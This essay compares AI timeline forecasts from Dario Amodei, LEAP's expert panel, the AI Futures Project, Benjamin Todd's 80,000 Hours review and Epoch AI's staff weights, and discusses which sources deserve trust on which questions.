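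The AI Futures Project's own forecasts show how much predictions can change in a few months. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human programmers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reported that the group's dates had hardly changed and that its members were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, in November, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time left until a superhuman researcher by about half. Revising forecasts often is a good habit, but the group's confidence in August was misplaced, and the November dates could turn out to be just as unreliable.

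The age of LEAP's forecast probably explains only part of why its date is so late. If METR's report had halved the experts' wait as well, their overall midpoint would move from about 2057 to about 2042, which is still at least a decade after Amodei's date, even with the correction for lab leaders' optimism. The panel would also be unlikely to move that far. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact after nine months of rapid progress, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer on the ten-point scale.

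### Different weights for different questions

Someone asking about next year's models needs different sources from someone planning a pension. These ratings are rough judgments based on what each source can see and what it has got right:

| Question | Amodei | LEAP's experts | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will next year's models be able to do? | High | Low | High |
| When will AI automate AI research? | High on the current pace, medium on the date | Low | High |
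| When will AI transform the economy? | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Is AGI decades away? | Low | Medium | Low |

On next year's models, the forecasts of Amodei and the AI Futures Project deserve more weight than those of LEAP's experts. Amodei can see early versions of the models, and the AI Futures Project follows the trends full-time. LEAP's experts have predicted slower progress than actually occurred on this kind of question.

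Amodei can observe almost directly how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic today. The date when AI will fully automate AI research is a forecast, and the AI Futures Project has an advantage there because it publishes its methods, so people like Tadepalli can find the weak points. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the date of full automation from the question of whether progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He thinks METR's report is strong evidence that automation is near, but only moderate evidence for the acceleration. A reader could sensibly trust the AI Futures Project much more on the date of automation than on the acceleration.

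Economic effects depend on customers, regulators and factories as well as on AI. Amodei has Anthropic's sales figures but admits he is much less sure about these effects than about the technology. LEAP includes economists, and its impact question is about the effects themselves. The AI Futures Project's November forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and companies can take years to put new capabilities to use.

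LEAP is the most useful of the three for judging the chance that AGI is decades away, because its experts spread their probabilities across the century. Its rating is only medium because nobody has shown much skill at forecasting technology 30 years ahead. The AI Futures Project's methods mostly extend trends that are a year or two old, so they are of little use if those trends break. If the AI "geniuses" Amodei predicts haven't arrived by the end of 2036, he will have been wrong about something fundamental, and his next date would deserve little trust.

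### How Todd and Epoch AI weighed the sources

Benjamin Todd compared five groups of forecasters for 80,000 Hours. In an earlier review, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how likely various forecasters were to be well calibrated about AGI or similarly transformative AI, then averaged their answers to get weights.

| Source | Date of a 25% chance, in Todd's review | Todd's main doubts | Epoch AI's average weight |
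|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | 2026 | Hype, selection, past optimism | Not rated |
| Published AI researchers | About 2032 | Inconsistent answers, no forecasting expertise | 8% |
| Metaculus | 2027 | Unusual interest in AI | 23% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2047 | Little knowledge of AI, forecasts already falsified | Not rated |
| Samotsvety | About 2029 | Selected for thinking AI is a big deal | 40% |

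The other 29% of Epoch AI's weight went to Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who had published detailed timelines. The staff disagreed a lot about some sources, giving the researchers between 1% and 18% and Cotra between 5% and 47%.

Todd and Epoch AI differ most about company leaders. Todd gives them some weight because they can see unreleased models and have been accurate recently. Epoch AI covered only forecasts that came with a detailed explanation and clear probabilities, which most leaders don't provide. That is a sensible rule for a review, but it leaves out the people with the most private information.

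Todd and Epoch AI also judge the survey of researchers differently. Todd thinks it reduces selection bias because it reaches well beyond the people building AGI. Epoch AI says its staff disagreed about the survey's method, and notes that it was the only forecast in the list that relied on people opting in. Both points are right, since the survey is sent to a broad group but only a minority responds.

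Samotsvety does well in both reviews, although Todd worries about its members' self-selection. Epoch AI reports that most of its staff were familiar with Samotsvety and Metaculus and trusted their forecasting ability. Familiarity can justify trust, but the trust may also reflect people in the same small field rating one another highly.

Todd puts some weight on every group, without giving numbers, and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though one that many experts reject. This is vague, but Epoch AI's numerical weights are easier to misuse, because they apply to forecasts from about 2022 and early 2023 and Epoch AI itself warns against taking them literally. Someone judging a forecast from 2026 can still use Epoch AI's reasons for the weights, but not the weights themselves.

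### Three policies and the best objection to each

One defensible policy is to give insiders' forecasts more weight. Insiders saw AI speeding up its own development before most outsiders did, and Amodei's February guesses pointed towards what METR later measured. The best objection is that their view of AI research being automated gives them much less insight into what happens after that. Anthropic's staff may know no more than hospital managers about the facts that determine whether an AI that is brilliant at machine learning can soon run a hospital's accounts or plan a clinical trial.

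Another option is to rely on calibrated forecasters, who have earned trust by being right about many other things and have less to gain from predicting an early date. But their skill comes largely from knowing how often similar things have happened, and AI that speeds up its own development has no close precedent. In the XPT, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by even more than the experts did. Forecasters who know AI well avoid part of this problem, but they chose to specialise in AI, so the selection effect applies to them too.

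The last policy is to distrust everyone and examine the arguments directly, which Todd mostly prefers. Its advantage is that a good argument doesn't depend on who makes it. But explicit models of AI progress give a far wider range of dates than forecasters do. In Epoch AI's review, a model by Cotra, based on an estimate of the compute needed to match the human brain, gives a median of 2052. Another treats each year of AI research so far as a failed attempt and gives a median after 2100. A third counts the discoveries still needed and gives a median after the year 3000. The medians of the five human forecasts in the same review range only from 2039 to 2060.

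Choosing between such models takes as much judgment as choosing between experts. Epoch AI's staff gave the model based on failed attempts weights ranging from 8% to 50%. Someone who builds a new model still needs inputs, and has to trust Anthropic or METR for the current pace of AI research inside Anthropic.
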